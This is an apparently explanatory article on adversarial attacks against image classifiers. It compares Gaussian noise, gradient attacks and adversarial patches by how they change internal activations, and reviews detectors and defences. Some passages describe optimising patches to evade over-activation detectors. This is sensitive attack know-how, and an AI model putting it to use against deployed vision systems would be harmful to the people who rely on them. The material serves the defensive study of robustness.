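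To test whether real networks follow the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet case, the network classified 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the formula describes the boundary with one class, which may not be the nearest boundary.

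A second result makes no assumption about the model. If the error rate under Gaussian noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The bound is on distances from noisy images, so it doesn't prove that the clean image is close to an error.

The two papers are compatible. Fawzi and colleagues show that noise must be far longer than an attack to change a label, and Ford and colleagues show that when noise does sometimes change the label, it indicates how short a successful attack can be. The need for long noise may also explain why training on noisy images gave moderate protection against attacks in Ford's experiments but almost none in Goodfellow's. Ford's training noise on CIFAR-10 had a σ of up to 0.4, which gives it a length of about 22, while the attacks in the distance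 measurements stayed within a length of 1. Goodfellow's noise was no larger than the attack. The data and networks also differed, so noise strength may not be the whole explanation.

### How the change grows through the layers

A detector reads the activations between the input and the output. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, followed both kinds of perturbation through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. If f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations at layer ℓ, they computed

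E_ℓ = ‖f_ℓ(x') − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖

which is the size of the change relative to the size of the clean activations. They averaged it over 30 images attacked with a repeated form of FGSM at an ε of 16/255, and made the same measurement for Gaussian noise. The relative change from the attack grew from layer to layer and ended far above the change from noise.

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) explain why noise tends to fade as it passes through a network. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, with a norm 10% of the input's, and found that the relative change shrank rapidly in the layers above. A trained layer stretches some directions much more than others. The signal from an ordinary image lies largely along the directions the layer stretches most, while noise spreads evenly over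 all of them, so the layer amplifies the signal more than the noise.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has 100 inputs, multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves the other 99 alone. A signal of length 10 along the stretched direction comes out with length 100. Noise of length 1, spread over all 100 directions, comes out with length about 1.4, so the relative change drops from 10% to 1.4%. If an attacker instead puts the whole unit of change into the stretched direction, it comes out with length 10 and the relative change stays at 10%. If the network stretches the attack's direction more than the signal's, the relative change grows, as it does in Inception v3.

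Liao and colleagues also have evidence that direction matters more than size. They trained a network to clean attacked images by matching their pixels to the originals. On the strongest attacks aimed at the classifier itself, it cut the average pixel error by over 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without cleaning. The remaining error grew again in the upper layers. They then trained another network to match the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. Its output differed from the original images by more than the attacked images did, but the change in the top layer fell to about the level caused by random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. The size of a perturbation in the pixels is therefore a poor predictor of how much change a detector that reads the top layer will find there.

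*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compares activations in the middle of a ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, on clean images and their attacked versions. The attacked versions also produced extra activity, scattered over parts of the image without relevant content.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them together, show a similar build-up. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares the activations for each square before and after an attack. In layers 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of these activations had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 to their clean versions, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The attack's effect spread to more neurons in layers 9 to 11, then declined sharply in the final layer, so a detector attached there may miss the attack's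 strongest effects.

### Where the activations end up

An attack shifts the final scores towards a wrong class, but the intermediate activations need not resemble those of that class. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) examined this in a ResNet-50 in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They took the activations at 100 random positions in each of 1,000 images, both clean and attacked with PGD, and plotted them in two dimensions. The clean and attacked distributions already differed after the first of four blocks of layers. After the fourth, they hardly overlapped, even though many of the positions must have shown only background. If the attack had turned cat features into ordinary dog features, the pooled distributions would have stayed much the same. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that the attack produces features that clean images do not.

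This is compatible with the small early change in Liao's curves and the transformer measurements, because a small change can still separate two distributions if it happens in the same direction on every image. The width of a gap in the plots means little, since the main plotting method, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve larger distances. The researchers got consistent results with two other plotting methods.

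They also tested how much the early layers matter by resetting and retraining part of a network while freezing the rest. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers on attacked images made the network much more resistant, but retraining only the late layers did not. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers. Conversely, retraining the first two modules of a resistant network on clean images removed its resistance. On ImageNet, the middle layers also mattered.

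The clean separation in Siddiqui and Breuel's plots is hard to reconcile with Lorenz and colleagues' finding that most one-class detectors do badly on gradient-based attacks. One difference is that Siddiqui and Breuel pooled many activation vectors, whereas those detectors must judge each image alone. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that detectors would do better with many vectors per image than with one. They did not include images with random noise, so their plots don't show whether noise of the same size would also have moved the activations away from the clean ones.

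An earlier and simpler measurement has a similar gap. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) applied principal component analysis to pixels rather than activations. The method finds the directions in which images vary most, ranks them by variance, and expresses each image as a list of coefficients, one per direction. Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each coefficient by its usual spread in clean images, then computed the variance of the lowest-ranked ones, which for CIFAR-10 were the 2,500th to the last. Adversarial images had abnormally high variance in these coefficients.

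| Data | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also tried to make attacks that kept the variance within one standard deviation of its average on clean images. They failed for every MNIST digit and for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Random noise would probably set off this detector too. Independent noise adds the same variance in every direction, and the low-ranked directions have almost no variance in clean images. If a direction normally has a standard deviation of 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 raises the scaled variance from 1 to 10. On MNIST, FGSM images were more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average, probably because some pixels at the edge of the digits are black in almost every image. Any change to those pixels would look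 extreme, whether or not it was computed from a gradient. So the test is good evidence that attacked images contain unnatural fine detail, but only weak evidence that nothing except an attack produces it.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions in recent models

Blur, like noise, can degrade an image without an attacker. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared Gaussian noise with Gaussian blur in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They call these corruptions "adversarial", but they ran no gradient-based attacks. Among other things, they measured the entropy of the model's attention weights, which determine how much each square of the image draws on every other square. Entropy is high when the weights are even. Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and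 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17.

Blur and noise both made attention more concentrated in the earliest layers and more spread out in later layers. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on corrupted images. Fine-tuning on blur reduced the later spread on blurred images, while fine-tuning on noise made a difference mainly around layers 2 to 5.

Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise barely changed accuracy on blurred ones. Even two unguided corruptions can therefore differ enough that adapting a network to one hardly helps with the other. The researchers also decomposed activations near the end of the network into a large dictionary of features and compared each blurred image's features with those of its original. Fine-tuning left the similarities almost unchanged,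 so a detector could still pick up the blur in images the network had learned to classify correctly.

Changes to an image's content can also shift activations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports consistent activation shifts in vision-language models when an image carries a small text overlay.

Some detectors also use noise as a probe, adding it to an input and watching the output. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) applies this idea to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as points in a shared space. The experiments added noise of increasing strength to clean images and to images attacked with 100 steps of PGD, at an ε of 4/255 or 8/255, and measured how far each image's point moved. The points for attacked images moved slightly less than those for clean images under weak noise, but much further under strong noise. This reversal occurred on all eight of the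 specialised image collections, and on ImageNet and four variants of it.

A detector that uses weak noise and treats movement as a sign of attack would thus rank attacked images as slightly safer than clean ones. Attacked images may move less because 100 steps carry them well past the decision boundary, where small disturbances can't bring them back. DeepFool images lie just past the boundary, so they might not show the same false stability.

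### Noise strong enough to change the label

So far we have mostly compared attacks that change the label with noise that leaves it unchanged. When noise does change the label, it must have shifted the scores as far as an attack would.

In the linear example, the clean image had a score of 5, which puts it 1.29 from the boundary. The smallest signed step that brings the score to zero has a length of about 1.6, and moves the image 1.29 towards the boundary and about 1 in other directions. Gaussian noise needs a σ of 0.55 to cause errors 1% of the time, which is enough to obscure a real photograph and gives the noise a length of about 215. A draw that causes an error also moves the image at least 1.29 towards the boundary, but almost all of its length is in other directions. A detector can't separate the two using the score alone, but it could easily do so if it also measured the other directions,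 unless later layers suppress the difference.

Real networks make mistakes under weaker noise than this, as the panda shows. Ford and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice of image space through a clean image, an error caused by noise and an error found by PGD. Both errors lay in the same connected region of wrong answers, and in that slice the PGD error differed only in being closer to the clean image. But the slice leaves out most of the directions in which the noisy image has moved. It supports the view that attacks and noise cross the same boundary, but it doesn't show whether they produce the same activations. That question matters for tests like the one by Drenkow and colleagues, which keep only the noisy images that the network gets wrong.

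Training on noise doesn't remove these errors. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15 until it was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images, but it was only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images.

They also found that JPEG compression, a small and unguided change, had a very large effect. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate under the heaviest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files. The two versions look almost identical to a person, yet in one example the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. Unguided changes are expected to cancel out when they are independent at each pixel. Compression errors depend on the image and affect neighbouring pixels together,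 which is probably why they don't cancel out here. Saving clean and altered images in different file formats could therefore spoil a comparison between them.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, changes the traces that attacks leave in activations. When Siddiqui and Breuel repeated their plots with an adversarially trained network, the clean and attacked distributions nearly coincided, down to the positions of individual peaks. Some attacks on such networks still succeed. The researchers infer that these attacks turn one kind of normal feature into another, which attacks on ordinary networks do not need to do. They also say that detectors designed for ordinary networks fail on adversarially trained ones. The plots make that plausible, but the researchers did not run the detectors.

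*Feature Denoising* warns that comparing the amount of noise in activations is not straightforward between networks with different designs or training methods. Siddiqui and Breuel avoid part of the problem by comparing clean and attacked images within each network.

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both the distance to the nearest error and the network's tolerance to noise. The distance grew more than the linear formula predicts, making this network the worst fit of those they tested. Training on noise increased noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance less. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network resisted small attacks better but tolerated noise no better, which Ford and colleagues attribute to the network's departure from linearity.

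Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on other corruptions. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network was about 55% accurate, compared with about 86% for the ordinary one.

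## What an adversarial patch does to activations

A gradient-based attack adds up tiny effects from every pixel. An adversarial patch changes only about 5% of the pixels, so it has far fewer effects to add, but each can be much larger because the pixels in the patch may take any value.

### A patch in a linear model

In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values. To raise the linear score s(x) = w · x as much as possible, an attacker sets each of these values to 1 where its weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this changes them by 0.5 on average.

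Suppose for simplicity that every value moves by exactly 0.5. The perturbation then has an L2 norm of 0.5 · √7,500, or about 43, compared with 12.2 for a gradient step of 8/255 over the whole image. If m is the average size of a weight, the two perturbations change the score by

patch: 0.5 · 7,500 · m = 3,750 m

full-image step: (8/255) · 150,528 · m ≈ 4,722 m

The patch moves the score about 79% as far as the full-image step. With the bell-shaped weights used earlier, the shifts are 29.9 and 37.7, both several times what it takes to overturn a clean score of 5. A noise patch with changes of the same size but random signs would typically move the score by 0.43.

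This toy model leaves out most of what makes real patches work. Each position has its own weights, so a pattern computed for one corner would do little more than random noise in another, whereas real patches often work in many places. The score is the sum of a contribution from the patch, which is the same for every image, and one from the untouched pixels, which the patch can't change. In a deep network the two interact, so a patch can change how the network responds to the rest of the image. The toy model's weights are also random, so no region matters more than any other. In a photograph the object usually matters most, and a patch that covers it also removes evidence for the correct label.

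### How a local change spreads

A convolutional network arranges its activations in grids called feature maps. Each cell holds one activation per feature, which the network computes from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 cells. The network uses the same weights for every window, so a pattern can have a similar effect in different places.

A cell's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. One layer of 3-by-3 windows gives a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels, and a second layer makes it 5 by 5. The field grows faster once the network skips positions, because neighbouring cells then lie several pixels apart in the image.

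Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a formula for the number of cells a patch can reach. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring cells s pixels apart, it is at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉ cells per side

where the brackets mean rounding up. A cell is within reach if its receptive field overlaps the patch by at least one pixel. That can happen at p + r − 1 positions along each side, and the network has a cell at every s-th position.

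ResNet-50 has four groups of layers. Applying the formula at the end of each group gives these figures for a 50-pixel patch:

| Layer group | Cells in the map | Receptive field in pixels | Cells within the patch's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 by 56 | 35 by 35 | 21 by 21 (14%) |
| Second | 28 by 28 | 99 by 99 | 19 by 19 (46%) |
| Third | 14 by 14 | 291 by 291 | All |
| Fourth | 7 by 7 | 483 by 483 | All |

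By the end of the third group, every activation could in principle depend on the patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore build their defence on networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNet-17. Its receptive field is 17 pixels and its cells are 8 pixels apart, so the same patch can reach at most 9 by 9 cells, about 12% of the map.

The formula counts every cell the patch can influence, however weakly. A pixel in the middle of a cell's receptive field has far more influence than one at the edge, because more paths lead from it to the cell. With two layers of three-cell windows in one dimension, three paths lead from the middle pixel and one from each end. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a theoretical result that influence falls away from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the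 square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The theory relies on strong assumptions but agrees well with experiments. For the last map of ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured a radius of 71 pixels, a little over two cells. A patch can therefore affect the whole map, but most of its effect stays near its own position.

### Tokens and attention

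A vision transformer divides the image into squares and represents each one by a token, a list of numbers that it updates from layer to layer. With the common choice of 16-pixel squares, a 224-by-224 image has 196 tokens. The squares don't overlap, so r and s are both 16, and the formula gives at most 5 by 5 tokens for a 50-pixel patch. The patch touches five squares along a side in only one of sixteen alignments, so it usually touches 4 by 4, which is 16 tokens, or 8% of the total.

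That is the reach before any attention takes place. In an attention layer, each token i compares its query q_i with the key k_j of every token j, and the match determines how much i draws on j. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_n), summed over all tokens n

The layer then updates token i with the average of all the tokens' values, weighted by a_ij. These weights need not depend on distance in the image, so a single layer can carry the patch's effect to every token.

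If all matches are equal at first, the 16 patch tokens get 8% of the attention. If the patch then raises the match with its own keys by 4, each of its tokens counts exp(4), or about 55, times as much as an ordinary one, and together they get 83%. The entropy measure that Gao and colleagues used for blur and noise would fall from 5.28 to 3.64, which means attention would become more concentrated.

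In this example, the patch's values dominate because the attention weights favour them, even if the values aren't large. A detector that looks for unusually large activations could miss such a patch, but one that checks the attention weights might catch it. The calculation illustrates a possible mechanism and doesn't show how often real patches use it, but researchers have designed defences around it. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) lists one that restricts token attention in vision transformers to counter universal patches.

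### The argument for over-activation

For convolutional networks, several research groups have argued that patches must leave a recognisable trace. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. A patch changes only a small region of the image.
2. The network combines evidence from the whole image, so the features near the patch must outweigh those everywhere else.
3. To do so, some of them must have unusually large activations.
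4. A gradient-based attack can spread its effect over all the features, so it produces a different pattern.

Suppose a network averages class scores over the 49 cells of its last feature map, and on a clean image each cell's score is 1 point higher for the correct class than for a wrong one. A patch that controls four cells must overcome the 45-point lead from the other cells, so its cells must score the wrong class higher by more than 11 points each. An attack that can alter all 49 cells only has to shift the difference in each cell by slightly more than 1 point.

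Xiang and colleagues looked for this imbalance in ResNet-50, using patches that covered 3% of the image. They passed each cell of the last map through the classifier's final layer to see which class scored highest for that cell alone. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a wrong class scored highest in 15.3% of the cells on clean images and 56.4% on patched ones. The right class still scored highest in the other 43.6%, yet the network misclassified 99.1% of the patched images. A simple vote among the cells would have been close, but the average was lopsided because some cells near the patch gave extremely high scores to the wrong class.

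On the full ImageNet data, 59.9% of the cells favoured a wrong class on clean images, and 84.4% did with a patch. The patch therefore did damage both by making more cells favour a wrong class and through a few very strong cells.

### How large the features become

Yu and colleagues turned the second and third steps into an estimate. They treat the activations in each cell as a vector and use its length, or norm, as a measure of activation strength. For the attack to succeed, they derive the approximate condition

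Σ over cells ( √2 · ‖change caused by the patch‖ − ‖clean feature‖ ) > 0

The factor √2 comes from the fact that one change can both strengthen the wrong class and weaken the right one. The average change must therefore be at least 0.71 times the average clean norm. If the change were spread evenly, no cell would need more than that. Because the effect peaks near the patch, Yu and colleagues estimate that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean norm. On a 7-by-7 map, concentrating the whole change evenly in about 16 of the 49 cells would produce a change of that size in each.

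In a test on ResNet-50, with a patch that covered 5% of the image and appeared at random positions on ImageNet photographs, the ratio exceeded 2.2 for 99.2% of the images. This is good support for the estimate, but 2.2 isn't a strict minimum. The derivation assumes that clean features point exactly towards the correct class and that the patch changes them in the most effective direction. Neither assumption holds perfectly, and the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions.

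The effect also grew with depth, with average ratios of 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the end of the four layer groups. For the earlier groups, Yu and colleagues used the average change at the centre of the patch instead of the maximum, because the maps were less smooth. The low ratios in early layers are weak evidence of over-activation, because swapping an ordinary feature vector for another of the same length at right angles to it gives a ratio of 1.4, and any new object in the image could do that. Even swapping a vector of average length for its exact opposite would give only 2, so the ratios for the last two groups require features longer than average. Yu and colleagues also compared the length of the longest vector in the last map directly and found a clear gap between clean and patched images.

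To test whether patches depend on these long vectors, they shortened them. At many points in the network, their method cuts any vector longer than α times the average to that length and keeps its direction. With α = 1.1, it had this effect:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy on patched images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 73.3% | 0.3% → 59.6% |
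| Inception-V3 | 77.9% → 74.3% | 0.4% → 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% → 65.5% | 4.7% → 49.5% |

The researchers optimised the patches against the modified networks, so the attacks could adapt. The patches still did not regain most of their effect, which suggests that long vectors are a cause of a patch's success and not just a side effect. But accuracy fell by about 14 points in ResNet-50, so patches can do some harm without long vectors.

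The same experiments suggest that sharp changes in pixel values are a much less dependable sign of a patch, since a patch can evidently work without them. A defence that smooths areas with such changes left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 1.0% once the attacker took the smoothing into account.

Clipping was somewhat less effective against long, thin patches. Accuracy was 55.4% for a patch four times as wide as it was tall, spanning over 44% of the image's width, compared with 58.3% for a square one. This is as expected from the argument, because a wider patch reaches more cells, so each can contribute less. Accuracy fell further, to 50.6%, for patches optimised for one image. Yu and colleagues' derivation assumes a patch that works on many images, and they say they can't yet explain why clipping still helps against single-image patches. The same group extended the approach in *Improving Adversarial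 Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025).

### Over-activation in other networks and in photographs

*LanCe* (2019) had already described patches as patterns without recognisable content that produce abnormally strong activations. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, used this trace to locate patches. For each feature in a layer they compute

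z = (activation − average on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

and look for connected areas where z is far from zero. Averaging over neighbouring cells removes isolated peaks. They make one heat map from early layers, which shows the location precisely, and another that includes deep layers, which is blurrier but better at separating patches from harmless content. Their detector, Z-Mask, combines the two and covers the suspicious pixels.

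The tests covered three networks that label every pixel of a street scene and three that find objects in photographs. The street scenes measured 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, and the patches on them ranged from 300 by 150 to 600 by 300 pixels, or about 2% to 9% of the image. Z-Mask and two simpler detectors, which add up the activations in a single layer, separated patched images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

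A random patch of the largest size served as a control for the damage. In BiseNet, one of the street-scene networks, it lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.687 to 0.653, while the optimised patch lowered it to 0.220. The optimised patterns therefore caused most of the damage. But the AUROC compares patched images only with clean ones, so it doesn't show whether random patches also cause over-activation.

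Over-activation doesn't seem to be entirely specific to optimised patches, though. Z-Mask leaves an image unchanged unless its score passes a threshold. On clean images, the overlap for the DDRNet network was 0.778 with or without Z-Mask. On images with random patches, turning Z-Mask on lowered it from 0.761 to 0.731, so Z-Mask must have covered something in at least some of them. Over-activation also doesn't always mean that an attack succeeded. A medium-sized optimised patch lowered the score of RetinaNet, an object-finding network, from 0.359 to 0.304, about as much as a larger random patch did, yet the detectors caught it every time.

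Printed patches caused slightly weaker over-activation than digital ones. Rossolini and colleagues tested detection on over 1,000 photographs that each contain a printed patch and 1,000 clean photographs from another collection. Z-Mask's AUROC was 0.986 with one network and 0.987 with another, and the two simpler detectors scored between 0.953 and 0.980. Differences between the collections may have made detection easier, but the results suggest that the over-activation survives printing and photographing.

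In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) summed the first-layer activations at each position, selected the 200 strongest positions, and used a clustering algorithm to count the groups they formed. On 10,000 random ImageNet images, about 75% of the patched versions had a single cluster, while more than 75% of the clean versions had more than three. Covering the area where activations were concentrated usually restored the right answer on patched images and seldom changed the answer on clean ones. They suggest that a patch must produce strong early activations or its effect would fade on the way through the network.

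This need not conflict with the ratio of 1.05 that Yu and colleagues found at the end of the first layer group, because the two studies measured different things. Features of fairly ordinary size can still include the strongest 200 in an image, especially if they all respond to the same busy texture. Many first-layer features respond to edges and contrast, so a high-contrast noise patch might well produce a similar cluster.

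### Patches designed to avoid large activations

All these measurements are of patches made in the usual way. If over-activation is necessary for a patch to work, an attacker who tries to avoid it should lose most of the attack's effect.

Han and colleagues added a penalty for strong first-layer activations to the patch's objective. As they increased the penalty, their detector's success rate fell to 82.1%, but the attack's own success rate fell to 7.9%. Rossolini and colleagues optimised patches for

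(1 − β) · (low over-activation) + β · (damage to the output)

and varied β between 0.1 and 1. Lower values weakened both the activations and the damage. When they optimised patches to avoid setting off Z-Mask on DDRNet, the patches that escaped detection did no harm.

These results support the third step of the argument, but the same people designed both the defences and the attacks on them. An attacker with a different objective or more computing time might find a better compromise.

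Xiang and colleagues prove that, in networks with small receptive fields, their defence limits the evidence a patch can leave for a wrong class. The defence sets negative evidence to zero and then, for each class, removes the window of cells with the most evidence for it. The window is large enough to hold every cell the patch can reach. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch's window. If the defence removes the patch's window, t remains. If it removes another window, that window held at least as much evidence as the patch's, so at most t remains. This limit holds whatever the size of the activations the patch produces.

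The guarantee covers only images on which the right class stays ahead even in the worst case. For patches covering 1% of the pixels, the best version on ImageNet was 55.1% accurate on clean images, and its answer was guaranteed to be right for 32.3% of them. For patches covering 3%, the guaranteed share fell to 19.7%.

The proof does not extend to an ordinary ResNet-50, where a patch can affect every cell of the last map. When Yu and colleagues tried the masking on this network with a window of 4 by 4 cells, accuracy on patched images rose from 0.3% to 33.8%, compared with 59.6% for clipping. Removing the most affected area helps considerably, but enough of the patch's effect spreads beyond that area, or survives in some other way, to fool the network on many images.

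### The same objective for a patch and for faint noise

The last step of the argument, that a patch and a gradient-based attack produce different patterns, is hard to test with ordinary attacks because their objectives also differ. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) used the same objective for both, which was to change the last feature map of ResNet-50 as much as possible, without regard to any class. They optimised a 50-by-50 patch near the top-left corner and a faint pattern over the whole image, which they call noise although they computed it from gradients. The objective did not count changes to the cells directly beneath the patch.

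The patch lowered the network's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.7%, and the faint pattern lowered it to 16.1%. The patch also changed the size of the features about eight times as much as the faint pattern did. Its effect was strongest in the feature map cells around it, whereas the faint pattern affected the whole map.

The patch and the faint pattern also changed different features. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers listed the 50 features that had changed most. The lists for the patch included only about 13% of all features, and the same ones recurred across images. The lists for the faint pattern included nearly all features, but most of these appeared in fewer than half of the images' lists.

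Labarbarie and colleagues then tried to make each attack change the features that the other changed most. Optimising the patch this way made it change the faint pattern's main features about ten times as much as before, but optimising the faint pattern hardly increased its effect on the patch's main features. Both modified attacks were less effective than the originals.

A detector that recognises patches by which features they change could therefore fail against a patch designed to change other features. The concentration of changes around the patch's position may be harder to disguise, since it follows from the structure of the network. The size of the changes is less informative here, because the objective directly rewarded large ones. A patch optimised only to change the label might cause smaller ones. The faint pattern was also universal, so the experiment doesn't show how a patch compares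 with PGD perturbations computed separately for each image.

### Patches over the object

The claim that a patch must outweigh the rest of the image is the weakest of the four steps when the patch covers the object. Suppose the object fills nine of the 49 cells, each favouring the right class by 5 points, and the background favours neither class. A patch in the background has to overcome 45 points. If it covers six of the object's cells, it has to overcome only 15, and if it covers all nine, almost any activation is enough. Even a plain grey square might cause a mistake, as black and noise patches in the foreground sometimes did in the TrojAI tests.

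An attacker can choose between these strategies or combine them. In Labarbarie's experiment, a patch near the corner succeeded without covering the object, but one would also expect over-activation to be strongest in that case. Yu and colleagues placed their patches at random, so their averages include both patches that cover the object and patches that don't. Xiang and colleagues' guarantee allows for a patch on top of the object by assuming that the patch removes all evidence for the correct class within its reach.

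Clipping can fail when an object has weak features. Yu and colleagues show a photograph of chocolate sauce that the network still misclassified after clipping, probably because the sauce has little texture and its feature vectors were short enough for even a clipped patch to outweigh them.

### Natural objects that dominate an image

A single object can also decide the label of a clean image. If it produces the same concentrated pattern as a patch, a detector that looks for that pattern will raise false alarms. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) compares images by attribution, a score for how much each part contributed to the output. In a photograph of a yacht, the people on board were among the top 2% of positive contributions until a patch was added. The paper argues that physical attacks naturally concentrate the contributions in one place.

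Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, tested how much a network's predicted label depends on the most important pixels in an image. They ranked the pixels using gradients at the last convolutional layer, removed the top 100 at a time, and recorded how far the predicted label fell in the network's ranking of labels. On average over 200 images, the label fell faster for patched images than for clean ones.

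The difference was not reliable for individual images. When the important region covered most of the main object in a clean image, removing it could make the label fall just as far. Li and colleagues' detector, TaintRadar, therefore also finds the other labels whose scores rise most when the region is removed, and locates the area that was suppressing each one. These areas tend to coincide in a patched image, because the same few pixels suppress many labels, but are more scattered in a clean one, where a cat's tail and ears, for example, may suppress different labels. TaintRadar then removes only the area they have in common and checks how far the original label falls.

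The detector caught over 93% of patches in tests on general scenes, with a false positive rate of 6%. In face recognition, where the attacks included patterned glasses designed to fool the network about particular people, it caught over 73%. An earlier detector, which looks for objects that change the label of many images, caught 0.7% of these.

Layer depth also helps to tell patches from natural objects. Rossolini and colleagues found that ordinary parts of a scene can over-activate early layers too, but that the effect doesn't carry through to deeper ones. The separation isn't perfect. Yu and colleagues' clipping method, which shortens long vectors, made MobileNet-V2 about 6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, so some of those vectors were helping the network recognise real objects.

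## What happens when a detector meets another kind of perturbation

A cross-style test runs a detector on a different kind of perturbation from those it was fitted to. The results so far don't support a simple rule. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) found that the Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of PGD images but only 18% of images with a small patch. With larger patches, it apparently caught over 85%. In a separate test of detectors trained on FGSM and PGD, the Mahalanobis detector was more accurate on patches than on C&W, which is itself a gradient-based attack. These scores, like most of those below, come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Detectors generally score lower against attackers who know about them.

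### Wrong direction, wrong scale, wrong location

In the earlier example with two activations, the linear probe missed one perturbation because it pointed in the wrong direction and another because it was too faint. A detector can also miss a perturbation because of its location, and a simple model keeps the three reasons apart. Suppose a detector averages a network's activations over N positions in the image and takes a weighted sum of the averages, with weights w. A perturbation changes n of the positions. At each of these it moves the activations a distance r, at an angle θ to w. The detector's score then changes by

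change in score = ‖w‖ · r · cos θ · (n / N)

Training fixes ‖w‖, the length of w. The perturbation determines r, cos θ and n/N, and a small value of any one of them is enough to keep the score low.

Suppose a feature map has 49 cells, ‖w‖ = 1, and the average score on clean images is 0. The training attack moves every cell by 1 with a cos θ of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The threshold is halfway between the two scores, at 0.4.

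| Perturbation | Cells changed | r | cos θ | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | 49 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Strong change at right angles to w | 49 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Change pointing partly away from w | 49 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 | No |
| Fainter version of the training attack | 49 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | No |
| Small patch | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.20 | No |
| Larger patch | 16 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.78 | Yes |

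Changing the threshold doesn't help when the detector's direction, w, is wrong for the new perturbation. The AUROC stays near 0.5, or falls below it if the change caused by the perturbation points away from w.

When only the scale is wrong, the AUROC can still be high, and a lower threshold may catch the attack but cause more false alarms. A stronger perturbation should also be easier to detect, which an experimenter can check.

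The detector misses the small patch because of where the changes are. The patch moves each of its four cells three times as far as the training attack does, but the other 45 cells bring the average down. A detector that used the highest cell instead of the average would give the patch a score of 2.4 and the training attack 0.8. Location can also matter in other ways. For instance, a detector may miss a perturbation if it has only learned to respond to changes in certain parts of an image.

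Real detectors are rarely this simple, and a detector can miss a perturbation for several reasons at once. The model still helps interpret published scores, because each explanation implies a different result when an experimenter changes the detector's threshold or the perturbation's strength or area.

### Stickers, glasses and masks on faces

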